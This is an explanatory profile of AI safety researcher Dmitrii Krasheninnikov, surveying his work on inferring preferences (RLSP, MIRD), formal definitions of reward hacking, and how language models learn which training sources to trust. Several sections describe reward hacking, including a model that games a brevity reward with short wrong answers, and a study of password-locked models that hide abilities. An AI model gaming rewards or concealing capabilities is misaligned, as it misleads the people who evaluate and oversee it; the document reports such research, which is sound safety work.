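# Dmitrii Krasheninnikov: career and research, from reward learning to language models

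## Career, collaborators and stated views

Dmitrii Krasheninnikov is a machine learning researcher who works on AI safety, the effort to keep increasingly capable AI systems from doing serious harm. He earned a master's degree in artificial intelligence at the University of Amsterdam, did research with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, spent a year at Sony AI in Zurich, and then became a PhD student at the University of Cambridge. Up to 2022, his published work was mainly about how machines can infer what people want and how formal descriptions of those wishes can go wrong. Since 2023 he has mostly studied language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, especially how training affects what they learn later and what traces it leaves inside them.

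### Amsterdam, Berkeley and Zurich

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to maximise a reward function, a rule that scores states or outcomes. Writing this rule by hand is error-prone, because the agent has no incentive to protect anything the rule leaves out. One alternative is to infer the rule from evidence about what people care about. Krasheninnikov's research began with this approach.

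As a second-year master's student, Krasheninnikov wrote on his homepage that he was working out "how an AI can robustly infer what humans want" from their behaviour. That version of the page is undated, but it lists a single publication, from the 2019 International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the field's main conferences. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that infers a person's reward function from one observed state of their environment. Krasheninnikov and Rohin Shah, then at Berkeley, are joint first authors. Krasheninnikov listed Amsterdam as his university and Jordan Alexander listed Stanford, but both noted that they had done the work at Berkeley. The other two authors, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, were Berkeley professors working on robotics and reinforcement learning.

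His next paper from Berkeley helps explain what "robustly" meant. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) considered what an agent should conclude when two sources of evidence about a person's wishes conflict. In their example, Alice says she wants the healthy avocado toast but almost always eats the cake. An algorithm that learns from her words will confidently infer that she prefers toast, and one that learns from her choices will confidently infer that she prefers cake. At least one of them relies on a bad assumption. Perhaps Alice only mentioned toast to impress her friends, or perhaps she wants to eat better but gives in to cake in moments of weakness. The standard method multiplies the likelihoods from the two sources, but when the sources conflict, this makes every candidate reward function very improbable, and Krasheninnikov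 and his coauthors expected the result to be useless. They wanted the agent to consider a broader range of reward functions instead, so that it would keep its options open while it gathered more information.

The third author, Herke van Hoof, was at Amsterdam, so the paper connects the two parts of Krasheninnikov's student years. It went online in March 2021, but the research is older. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) cites it as a 2019 work. By the 2021 version, Krasheninnikov's contact address was at Sony, which helps date what he did after his studies.

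Krasheninnikov writes on his later homepage that he worked with CHAI during and after his studies, and spent a year at Sony AI Zurich researching robotics and deep reinforcement learning. He does not say which year, but the address suggests that he was there in early 2021. None of the six publications he selects for the homepage is about robotics, so it gives little further detail about his work in Zurich.

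### Cambridge, Krueger and Turner

Krasheninnikov gives no starting date for his PhD, but 2021 or 2022 seems likely. He names David Krueger and Richard Turner as his supervisors. Krueger led a research group at Cambridge from 2021 to 2024, and their earliest joint paper on Krasheninnikov's list appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2022.

Krueger's group was part of the university's Computational and Biological Learning Lab. On the lab's website, Krueger listed the group's interests, including reward modelling and "reward gaming", the alignment of foundation models (large models trained once and then adapted to many uses), and how deep learning systems learn and generalise. Krasheninnikov's work at Cambridge covers similar topics. The 2022 paper, written with Krueger and others, formally defines reward hacking, in which an agent does better on an imperfect reward function but worse on the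 one people care about. His later papers are mostly about learning and generalisation in language models.

Krueger moved to Canada in 2024. Mila's profile *David Scott Krueger* lists him as an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal and a core academic member of Mila, the Quebec artificial intelligence institute. He has taken leave from the Montreal post for 2026. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, has funded a chair for him since 2025, and its profile *David Krueger* says he was also a research director at the UK AI Security Institute.

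Krasheninnikov stayed at Cambridge when Krueger left. *Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025), which reported that a language model's internal state reflects how recently the model trained on something, lists Krasheninnikov and Turner at Cambridge and Krueger at Mila. It is the only one of the six selected papers that Turner co-authored, and it appeared after Krueger's departure. This would be consistent with Turner taking on more of the supervision once Krueger was abroad, but co-authorship is a poor guide to who advises a student from week to week, and Krueger co-authored the paper too. Mlodozeniec, in *Bruno Mlodozeniec*, also names Turner and Krueger as supervisors, for a Cambridge PhD that began in January 2023.

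As of January 2026, Krasheninnikov's homepage described him as a PhD student at Cambridge. A February 2026 preprint lists affiliations for his five co-authors but not for him. This does not show that he had left Cambridge, and it is unclear whether he has finished his doctorate or taken another post.

### The Cambridge co-authors

Krueger is the only co-author who worked with Krasheninnikov throughout 2022 to 2025, while the others changed with the subject. On the reward hacking paper, the other co-authors were Nikolaus Howe and Joar Skalse, whom AIhub's *Joar Skalse* describes as an Oxford doctoral student working mainly on reward learning. Skalse and Krueger share the main credit for the paper.

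Dmitrii Krasheninnikov wrote a 2024 paper on language models with Egor Krasheninnikov, an equal first author, and Mlodozeniec. CIFAR's list of Krueger's publications also names Tegan Maharaj as a co-author. The paper, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), is about how ordinary training can lead a language model to learn more strongly from sources that have proved reliable. The experiments use fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a chosen dataset. This lets researchers control exactly what the model encounters and in which order, which they can rarely do during initial training on huge collections of text.

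Krasheninnikov also studied fine-tuning in a collaboration the same year with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether further training can bring out abilities that researchers have deliberately trained a model not to show.

By 2025 Krasheninnikov had begun studying the internal workings of language models. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes while it processes an input. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to test whether they carry a given piece of information. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and gives one of two answers, depending on whether the sum passes a threshold. If such a simple classifier is usually right about inputs it was not trained on, the activations must already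 contain the information in a form that is easy to extract, though the model may not use it.

Two of his 2025 papers, both using linear probes, won recognition at ICML workshops that year. *Fresh in memory* was a runner-up for best paper, and a paper on detecting high-stakes conversations received an outstanding paper award. Alex McKenzie is the first author of the second paper, followed by Urja Pawar, Phil Blandfort, William Bankes, Krueger and Ekdeep Singh Lubana, with Krasheninnikov last. In machine learning, the last author is usually the person who guided the project, so he may by then have been advising other researchers as well as running his own experiments.

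He is also the last author of the February 2026 preprint *Moral Preferences of LLMs Under Directed Contextual Influence* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026). Blandfort, McKenzie and Pawar worked with him again, along with Tushar Karayil and Robert Graham. Krueger is not an author. The researchers asked five language models to choose which of two groups of people to save from death. The groups had one to ten members each and differed in one respect, such as age, wealth or gender. The researchers first posed each choice without context. They then repeated it with a nudge in the prompt, such as a remark that the user would personally prefer to save one group, and again with the nudge pointing the other way.

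The nudges shifted the models' choices significantly in 68.1% of cases, and the average shift was about 15 percentage points. When the models answered without reasoning first, around 24% of the nudges backfired and made the models less likely to choose the favoured group. The results for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast show why the researchers reversed each nudge. Without context or reasoning, it showed no significant preference between men and women, so a test that used only plain prompts would have rated it as neutral. Its choices did not change when the prompt cast it as a man, but when the prompt cast it as a woman, it saved the women in 99% of cases.

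Reasoning made most nudges weaker. It also made the models more consistent in saving the larger group. Without nudges, they did so 97% of the time with reasoning and 82% without it. However, reasoning strengthened the effect of worked examples in which the smaller group was always saved. The authors call the study a pilot, and a forced choice between two letters is very different from how a hospital, for example, would use such a system. The result still matters for testing models, because answers to bare questions can be a bad guide to how a model behaves when prompts contain the opinions and asides that real users include.

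### Views on AI risk

On his homepage, Krasheninnikov calls it plausible that within the next decade people will build systems "capable of doing everything humans can do using computers". He regards widespread use of such systems as inevitable and hopes to ensure that it will not lead humanity to "permanently lose control over our future".

The forecast covers only work done on a computer, not physical labour. Krasheninnikov calls it "plausible" without giving a specific probability, and he gives no argument for the timescale. The text comes from a copy of the homepage stored in January 2026, so he may have written it some time earlier.

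Krasheninnikov's aim is close to Krueger's, but the wording differs. Krueger describes his work as reducing the risk of human extinction from AI through technical research, education, governance and advocacy. Krasheninnikov writes about losing control, which could happen without anyone dying, and doesn't mention a political programme. The comparison rests on a sentence or two from each, so it is weak evidence that their views differ.

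His later research has some continuity with his student work, which was about inferring people's wishes correctly. People can lose control of an AI system because it gets their wishes wrong, but they can also lose control in other ways. His later topics (abilities that a model does not show, or information that it holds without reporting it) would matter even if the model's developers had described their wishes perfectly. This connection is an inference from the papers, as he has not published an account of why his interests moved in this direction.

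Krasheninnikov co-authored two papers from 2023 that take broader positions on the risks of AI, but both have so many authors that neither is good evidence of his own views. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, whose first author is Alan Chan, appeared at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. The profile *David Krueger*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), lists 22 authors for the paper. They call a system more agentic the more it pursues goals, plans far ahead and affects the world directly, without people specifying how. They argue that researchers should anticipate the harms of such systems before they are widely used, and that those who build and deploy them remain responsible for what happens.

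The other paper, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, has more than thirty authors. Stephen Casper and Xander Davies are listed first, and Krueger and Dragan appear further down. The paper examines a standard method for making chatbots helpful and polite. People compare a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict those judgments, and its predictions then serve as the reward function for training the chatbot. The paper describes how each step can fail, and separates the failures that better engineering could fix from those that are inherent to the method. The second group includes the problem that a single reward function cannot represent a society whose members want different things.

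## Inferring what people want and defining when rewards fail

A person who asks a robot to go to a door rarely adds that it should not break anything on the way. People forget to mention such wishes because their surroundings already satisfy them. If the reward function covers only reaching the door, a robot that maximises it will take the shortest path, even if that means knocking over a vase. The broken vase is a side effect, a change the robot causes that was not part of its stated task.

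One common remedy is to penalise the robot for changing things. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, a plain-language account of their research, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) objected that this also discourages changes people want. A robot sent to get coffee might buy a cup instead of making one, because making it would affect the water and the coffee maker. They proposed looking for clues in the room, since people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. An intact vase is evidence that its owner, Alice, wants it intact, because she would probably have knocked it over at some point if she did not care about it, and would have broken it if she wanted it broken.

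### How RLSP works

Shah and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It is a form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers someone's reward function from how they behave. IRL normally starts from recordings of that behaviour, but RLSP is given only a single state, s₀, in which the robot begins, so it has to work out what Alice might have done beforehand.

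RLSP assumes that Alice's reward for a state s has the form θᵀf(s). Here f(s) is a list of features, such as the number of broken vases or whether someone is standing on a carpet, and θ is a list of weights. The reward is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. The researchers choose the features by hand, and RLSP finds the weights. A negative weight on broken vases, for example, means that Alice dislikes them.

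RLSP connects the weights to behaviour by treating Alice as noisily rational. In state s, she chooses each action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes that action and keeps choosing later actions in this way. If two actions are about equally good, she picks almost at random, but if one is much better, she nearly always takes it.

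For any given weights, this model determines how probable each sequence of states and actions is. RLSP knows only how the sequence ended, so it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led there:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), summed over every past τ that ends in s₀.

The algorithm then uses gradient ascent to search for the weights that make s₀ most likely. It starts with some weights, calculates which small change would raise the likelihood fastest, makes that change and repeats. If Alice's past were known, ordinary IRL would supply the right change. RLSP instead averages the changes for all possible pasts, counting a past more heavily the more probable it is given s₀ and the current θ. It computes this average with dynamic programming, which reuses intermediate results instead of going through the pasts one by one.

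This yields an estimate of Alice's weights, θ_Alice. The robot also has a task, with its own weights θ_spec, and RLSP simply adds the two:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λθ_spec.

The number λ sets how much the stated task counts.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Alice is equally likely to be careless or careful. On each trip past the vase, a careless person has a 50% chance of leaving it intact and a careful person has a 95% chance. If the vase is intact after one trip, the probability that Alice is careful rises from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.5), or 66%. If it is still intact after three trips, the probability is 0.95³ / (0.95³ + 0.5³), or 87%. But if she never walks past the vase, it will be intact whether she is careless or careful, so the probability stays at 50%.

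### Tests in small rooms

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in gridworlds, simple simulated rooms made of squares, and compared it with three other methods. The first followed only the stated reward. The second also penalised any departure from the features of the starting state. The third, relative reachability, penalised the robot for making other states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing.

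| Test | Stated reward alone | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple picking | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy version | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
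| Batteries, hard version | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The toy train moves around a track by itself, so its position keeps changing. The robot that was penalized for any change immediately broke the train, which stopped it from moving. RLSP gave the train's position no weight, because a preference about it would not have helped to explain the state of the room.

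In the apple test, the stated reward was zero everywhere. The robot saw two apples in a basket, inferred that Alice had been picking them and picked more. The other methods gave the robot no reason to pick apples, since they can only discourage changes.

In the battery test, the train stops unless someone puts in a fresh battery every ten steps. The easy version rewarded the robot for keeping the train running and for being at a door, while the hard version rewarded it only for being at the door. RLSP inferred from the running train and the missing battery that Alice wanted the train to run. It also wrongly inferred that she disliked having batteries around, because using up batteries and getting rid of them leave nearly the same evidence. The mistake did no harm here, but it shows that RLSP can produce the right behaviour while being partly wrong about what someone wants.

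RLSP failed only when the vase was far from any route Alice was likely to have taken. As in the illustration, the robot could then infer almost nothing about her from the intact vase. In this test, the robot knew where Alice had started. When the researchers made every starting point equally likely, RLSP solved this test too, because her shortest route from some of those points would have gone through the vase. In the ordinary vase room, however, uncertainty about her starting point weakened the inferred dislike of broken vases.

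The researchers designed these rooms to show the method's properties, and they tuned λ and the corresponding settings of the other methods. The results therefore show that a single state can contain useful information about preferences, but they are weak evidence of how often RLSP would succeed in a real home.

### What RLSP has to know in advance

RLSP requires an exact model of how the world responds to actions. Without one, it could not determine whether Alice put the apples in the basket or they got there without her. It also requires a hand-made list of relevant features, and it cannot learn anything about preferences that involve features missing from the list.

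The algorithm also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. If the assumed time is too short, RLSP learns little because her few actions could have served many goals. If it is too long, RLSP can still infer what to avoid, since a vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence that Alice avoided breaking it. But RLSP becomes worse at inferring which tasks to carry out. For example, if it assumes Alice took 100 steps to collect two apples, it will infer that she isn't very interested in apples.

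Some preferences leave no trace of human effort. For example, people want oxygen in the air, but they did not put it there, so RLSP would not infer that they want it.

*Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021), which Krasheninnikov did not work on, relaxed the requirements for exact dynamics and hand-made features. Its version, Deep RLSP, uses one neural network to learn features and others to simulate backwards from the observed state. It compares these simulated pasts with what a person would have done under the current reward weights, and adjusts the weights until the two match. It still needs a simulator of the environment.

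The researchers tested Deep RLSP on simulated bodies in continuous motion. With ten snapshots of a two-legged "cheetah" running forward, it scored 6,917, about half the score of an agent trained on the true reward. A much simpler method, which rewarded the agent for resembling the average snapshot, scored 6,245 and did far better than Deep RLSP at running backward. Simulating the past was more useful for unusual skills. Deep RLSP learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg from a single snapshot, which the simpler method could not do.

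### When two sources disagree

Adding θ_Alice to θ_spec is a crude way to settle conflicts between them. If Alice's room is messy because she has been busy, RLSP will not infer that she likes tidiness, even if she has just asked the robot to clean. Shah and Krasheninnikov thought the robot should ideally notice the conflict and ask her.

In the paper with Alice's cake and avocado toast, Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied how a robot should reason while it waits for an answer. The robot cannot wait to act until it has learned everything, because a household robot that had to ask about wall colours before baking a cake would be impractical. It should do what is clearly useful and avoid irreversible steps that might turn out to be mistakes once it knows more.

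The authors set out four properties that a probability distribution over reward functions should have for this purpose:

- It should include every mixture that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other, in case both are partly wrong.
- It should include compromises between the two sources. If Alice says she wants the shortest flight but has usually booked cheap ones, she may prefer something in between.
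- Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the distribution should lead to it too.
- Behaviour based on each source should be about equally probable, so that neither drowns out the other.

No method they examined fully had all four properties, because trusting the sources where they agree helps the robot act but leaves it unprepared if both are wrong in the same way.

Their main proposal, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), draws a random proportion, say 30%, and simulates a set of action sequences in which about 30% pursue one reward function and the rest pursue the other. It then applies IRL to the whole set, as if one person with a single reward function had produced it. Repeating this with new proportions gives a range of reward functions. Krasheninnikov and his co-authors proved that each one leads to behaviour that is, on average, a blend of what the two sources recommend.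 As a result, an agent that follows any of them does at least as well, by Alice's true reward, as one that follows the worse of the two sources.

An experiment in a simulated kitchen demonstrated a drawback of this guarantee. Flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or toast, but no step can be undone. One source strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both slightly favoured pasta. With MIRD, the robot made dough, which keeps both cake and toast possible. With MIRD-IF, a variant that mixes the weights feature by feature, the robot left the flour alone in case Alice wanted pasta rather than cake or toast. The robot should make dough if one of the sources is right, but save the flour if each is wrong about a different food.

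The experiments used only this toy kitchen and did not test how well a robot could learn by asking questions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* later cited the work in support of a more optimistic point, that combining two sources that leave different questions open about a reward function always leaves less uncertainty than either does alone. However, that result applies to incomplete sources, whereas MIRD is meant for sources that may be wrong.

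### A formal definition of reward hacking

These methods all produce a proxy, a stand-in for the reward function people care about. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022), which Krasheninnikov coauthored, examined when a proxy is safe to optimise and gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Researchers had already used the term for cases such as a boat in a racing game that circled to collect bonus points instead of finishing the race.

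The definition compares policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under reward function R₁, with later rewards usually counting for less, and let J₂(π) be the same for R₂. The pair R₁ and R₂ is hackable, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

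Switching from π to π′ looks like an improvement under one reward function but makes things worse under the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room equally, so the true reward is 1 for each. The proxy gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other two rooms.

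| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |

The pair is hackable because the proxy ranks the attic above the other two rooms, while the owner ranks them the other way around. A proxy of 1, 1 and 0, which leaves out only the kitchen, is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or does not. In that case, no choice of rooms can score higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward.

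The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The attic policy earns 0.5 on both measures. The kitchen policy earns 0 on the proxy but 1 on the true reward, so the rankings conflict again.

The paper's main theorem shows that this happens in general. It covers environments with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent has more than one action and can reach every state. If the set of policies contains an open set, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on the policy set must be equivalent on it, meaning that they rank all its policies in the same order. A reward function is non-trivial if it does not give every policy in the set the same value. A set contains an open set if it includes some policy and every other policy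 whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's.

The proof relies on a policy's value, J, being a weighted sum. A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. J is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. Each reward function therefore has a direction of change in the visit counts that raises its value fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some change will raise one value and lower the other. An open set leaves room for a small step of this kind, which gives the two policies that the definition requires.

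The theorem applies to the set of all policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. It also applies to the set of policies that score close to the best possible, and to the set of nearly deterministic policies. Ignoring policies that a good learning algorithm would never choose therefore does not solve the problem.

For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues stated that an unhackable, non-equivalent proxy always exists, provided that at least two policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later showed that the theorem must also exclude the case where all the visit counts lie on a single line. In that case, a reward function can only rank the policies in one order along the line, rank them in the opposite order, or value them all equally, so no useful intermediate proxy exists. This minor correction doesn't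 affect the main theorem.

### What the theorem means in practice

Skalse and colleagues were pessimistic about rewarding a robot only for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, without describing everything else people value. The reward for dishes is then a proxy for those broader values, and the pair will be hackable. The same applies to reward functions that an agent learns from people, including those from RLSP, unless those functions rank every policy correctly. Skalse and colleagues recommended using learned rewards to train a policy in a safe setting, then checking the policy before deploying it.

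They also acknowledged that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if any change in policy would raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward, even though training may never find that change. It also counts harmless conflicts between the two rewards. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would get a low proxy reward and a high true reward, but it is unlikely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes.

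Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan argued in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) that the condition for being unhackable is too restrictive to be useful. They noted that designers choose proxies that work for familiar behaviour. Average speed, for example, reasonably measures traffic flow when people drive normally. Under their definition, a proxy must correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that some existing "base" policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy yields a lower true reward than the base policy achieved.

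This definition also suggests a remedy, which is to penalise the agent for straying too far from the situations and actions typical of the base policy. The authors proved that, with a suitable penalty, an improvement in the penalised proxy guarantees some improvement in the true reward. In simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood sugar control, and in training a language model, the penalty could prevent hacking while still improving on the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopted the same definition. The definition is better suited to judging a particular system, but it offers less protection, because a proxy can pass the test and still rank many policies wrongly. The result also depends on the choice of base policy.

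Other researchers have kept the original definition and applied it more widely. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* considers agents that plan with an imperfect model of their environment, and proves a theorem that includes the 2022 result as a special case. If the set of policies contains an open set, a model that does not rank all the policies correctly will either reverse the order of some pair or treat all the policies as equally good. The paper also shows, however, that large reversals cannot occur when an agent plans only a short way ahead with a fairly accurate model.

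*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition to study language models trained on several rewards at once. The researchers gave models one reward for correct answers to mathematical problems and another for short answers. When they simply added the two rewards, as RLSP does, the combined score rose while accuracy collapsed. Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, one model answered only "1", which is short but wrong. Brevity is easier to achieve than correctness, so training favoured it. The researchers then rewarded brevity only when the answer was correct. With this change, the model Qwen3-4B scored 0.581 on a measure that allows four attempts per problem, compared with 0.220 when the rewards were added.

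Many researchers still use "reward hacking" more loosely. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites the 2022 paper but applies the term to any effective, unintended way of obtaining reward, including exploiting software bugs. Reward hacking in this sense is something an agent has done, whereas hackability is a property of two reward functions that exists before any training.

Neither usage indicates how bad the outcome would be. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) addresses this with an idea taken partly from RLSP, that the present state of the world is much better for people than an arbitrary one because they have improved their surroundings over time. The paper compares an agent's results with two reference points, what would have happened without the agent and what a course of events unrelated to human preferences would be worth. A robot that breaks a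 vase falls slightly below the first. The closer an agent's results come to the second, the more it has undone of what people have built up, and the more catastrophic its performance.

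## How language models learn which sources to trust

A language model's behavior depends not only on rewards but also on its training text, which mixes accurate and inaccurate sources. From 2023, Krasheninnikov studied whether a model learns more from text that looks reliable.

In-context learning is when a model uses information in its prompt. Out-of-context learning is when it uses information that is not in the prompt but was stored during training in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose a model trains on the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". If someone later asks how to reach the tower from London and the model recommends travelling to Rome, it has internalized the sentence, meaning that it treats the sentence as true when answering related questions.

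### Where the term comes from

In a July 2024 summary on his website of the paper *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov wrote that he and his co-authors had coined the term "out-of-context learning". Sources from the time support this. The paper's earliest version, the 2023 workshop paper *Out-of-context Meta-learning in Large Language Models*, introduced "a phenomenon we call out-of-context meta-learning". In September 2023, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues wrote in a footnote to *Taken out of context* that they had taken "out-of-context" from Krasheninnikov's team. In October, a longer version by Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, *Meta- (Out-of-Context) Learning in Neural Networks*, defined "out-of-context learning" itself.

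"Out-of-context reasoning" is a separate term, and *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) credits it to Berglund's team. Owain Evans, a member of that team, now uses it for conclusions that require real reasoning, none of which appears in the prompt or the answer. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Evans gives the example of naming the winner of the literature Nobel in the year Taylor Swift was born, without first writing down the year.

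Krasheninnikov's team dropped their own term because many readers found it confusing. The NeurIPS conference had rejected the paper even though every reviewer voted to accept it, and he blames the rejection on this confusion. The version that appeared at ICML in 2024 uses the term implicit meta-learning (IML) instead. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and researchers usually design special algorithms to produce it. Here it is "implicit" because ordinary training, without such an algorithm, changes how strongly the model learns from later data.

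### The two-stage experiment

Krasheninnikov led the project, which started from what the authors call a "vague notion" of Krueger's, and wrote most of the paper. The team made up their own sources so they could control exactly which ones were reliable.

They chose 4,000 famous people, half men and half women, and prepared six questions about each, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. They replaced dates with decades or centuries, since an exact birthday could reveal who the person was. Then they replaced each name with a random five-character alias (shortened to three characters in the examples here).

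A definition links an alias to a name and consists of a tag, the alias and the name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tag, "qwerty", is a random string like the alias, so the model cannot rely on what it already knows about words such as "define". One tag represents a reliable source and always marks definitions that agree with the answers about an alias, while another represents an unreliable source and always marks definitions that contradict them.

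| Alias | Stage | Tag | Name in the definition | Answers about the alias in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xyz | 1 | Reliable | Cleopatra | Fit Cleopatra |
| abc | 1 | Unreliable | Socrates | Describe someone from the UK |
| bgn | 2 | Reliable | Charles Darwin | None |
| qwe | 2 | Unreliable | Marie Curie | None |

The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an openly available model with 2.8 billion parameters. In the first stage, the model trained on the definition of xyz and, as separate examples, on five of the six questions with their answers. Knowing that xyz is Cleopatra makes those answers easier to predict, so training encourages the model to internalize the definition, whereas the definition of abc doesn't help the model predict answers.

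The researchers then asked the sixth question about each alias. Compared with aliases that had no definition, the model did better on those with correct definitions and slightly worse on those with wrong ones. It had therefore internalized some of the wrong definitions, although they conflicted with the answers it was trained on.

The second stage used new people and contained only definitions. The researchers then asked the model all six questions about bgn and qwe, and counted answers as correct if they were true of Darwin and Curie. The model did better on aliases like bgn, whose definitions had the reliable tag.

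The two sets of definitions differed in how much they affected the model's answers to other questions. The model had not simply memorised one set better, since its training error was almost the same for both. Nothing in the second stage directly rewarded the difference, because that stage had no questions to answer.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the effect as small but significant. They averaged the results over 20 runs, each with new aliases, new tags and a new division of people into groups. The effect was considerably larger when they asked the model directly whom an alias referred to, for example "What is the name of bgn?", although it had never trained on such questions.

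These direct questions also produced a result that the authors could not explain. Definitions with a tag that the model had never seen in the first stage did better than those with the reliable tag. If the model had only learned to discount the unreliable tag, a new tag should do only about as well as the reliable one. This result makes it harder to describe the effect simply as growing trust in a reliable source.

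### What strengthens or weakens the effect

The effect depends on how well the tag predicts whether a definition is correct. When the tag was right half the time, it had no effect. When it was right 95% of the time, the model internalized wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct definitions with the unreliable one. In that case, the tag's accuracy on other aliases influenced the model more than the training answers about the alias itself.

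On direct questions, the effect appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition. This fits the "reversal curse", the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". For example, a model that has learned to produce "xyz" after "Cleopatra" may be unable to produce "Cleopatra" after "xyz".

Among the Pythia models, the effect became noticeable at about one billion parameters. The team also found it in Llama 2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models. On a harder set of questions about books, films and other creative works, only the largest GPT-Neo model showed it. The authors count T5-3B, which has a different architecture, as another replication, but the evidence is mixed. In one test neither stage showed a clear effect, and in others accuracy was falling during training.

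The effect was just as strong when the model trained on both stages at once. It weakened with larger batches (the groups of examples a model processes before each parameter update) and almost disappeared when one batch contained nearly all the data. However, performance on every group of questions also fell, so it is hard to tell whether large batches suppress IML in particular or just make the model learn less.

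Two further experiments tested whether the effect requires a pretrained language model. In one, the researchers trained a small model from scratch on aliases for numbers from 0 to 99. Each question asked whether an alias's number was in a list of eight numbers. The effect was weak but statistically significant over 50 runs, which used 12 training questions per alias. With more questions, the model could reach 99% accuracy, but the definitions then made no difference. This suggests that the effect depends on the definitions containing information that the model cannot easily learn from the questions.

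The other experiment used an image classifier. Each alias was a three-by-three grid of handwritten digits, and its definition gave a label for every digit. A row of black and white squares above the grid served as the tag. The classifier also learned more from definitions with the reliable tag, as long as there were at least 50 aliases, and the effect grew with their number.

### Why it might happen

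One proposed explanation, gradient alignment, concerns how training updates the model. The gradient g of an example's error shows how that error changes as each parameter changes, and training takes a small step in the opposite direction. If the model takes a step of size η to learn a definition, its error on a question changes by approximately

−η (g_definition · g_question).

The product in brackets is positive when the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, and learning the definition then also reduces the error on the question. If the product is close to zero, the model can learn the definition without getting better at the question.

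Earlier research had found that training in small batches favours parameters for which different examples have similar gradients. Krasheninnikov and his coauthors suggest that the first stage aligns the gradients of reliable definitions with those of the related questions. Training on a new definition with the reliable tag would then improve the model's answers to questions about its alias, even if those questions never appear in training.

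To test this, the researchers computed gradients for unseen aliases in a model that had been through only the first stage. They compared the gradients' directions using cosine similarity, which divides the product above by the lengths of both gradients. As predicted, the gradients for definitions and questions were better aligned when the definition had the reliable tag.

However, the earlier theory is about how much gradients vary, which relates more closely to the squared distance between them. On that measure there was no difference, or possibly a difference opposite to the one the theory predicts. The authors think this is because reliable definitions had longer gradients. The batch-size results fit the theory, but the general drop in performance makes them hard to interpret. Gradient alignment helps describe how a definition can affect later answers, but the cause of the alignment is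 still unclear.

The other proposal, selective retrieval, concerns how the model answers questions. In the first stage, the model might store definitions differently depending on their tags, and learn to look up the reliable ones when answering. It would then store new definitions with the reliable tag similarly to the earlier reliable ones, and so use them more.

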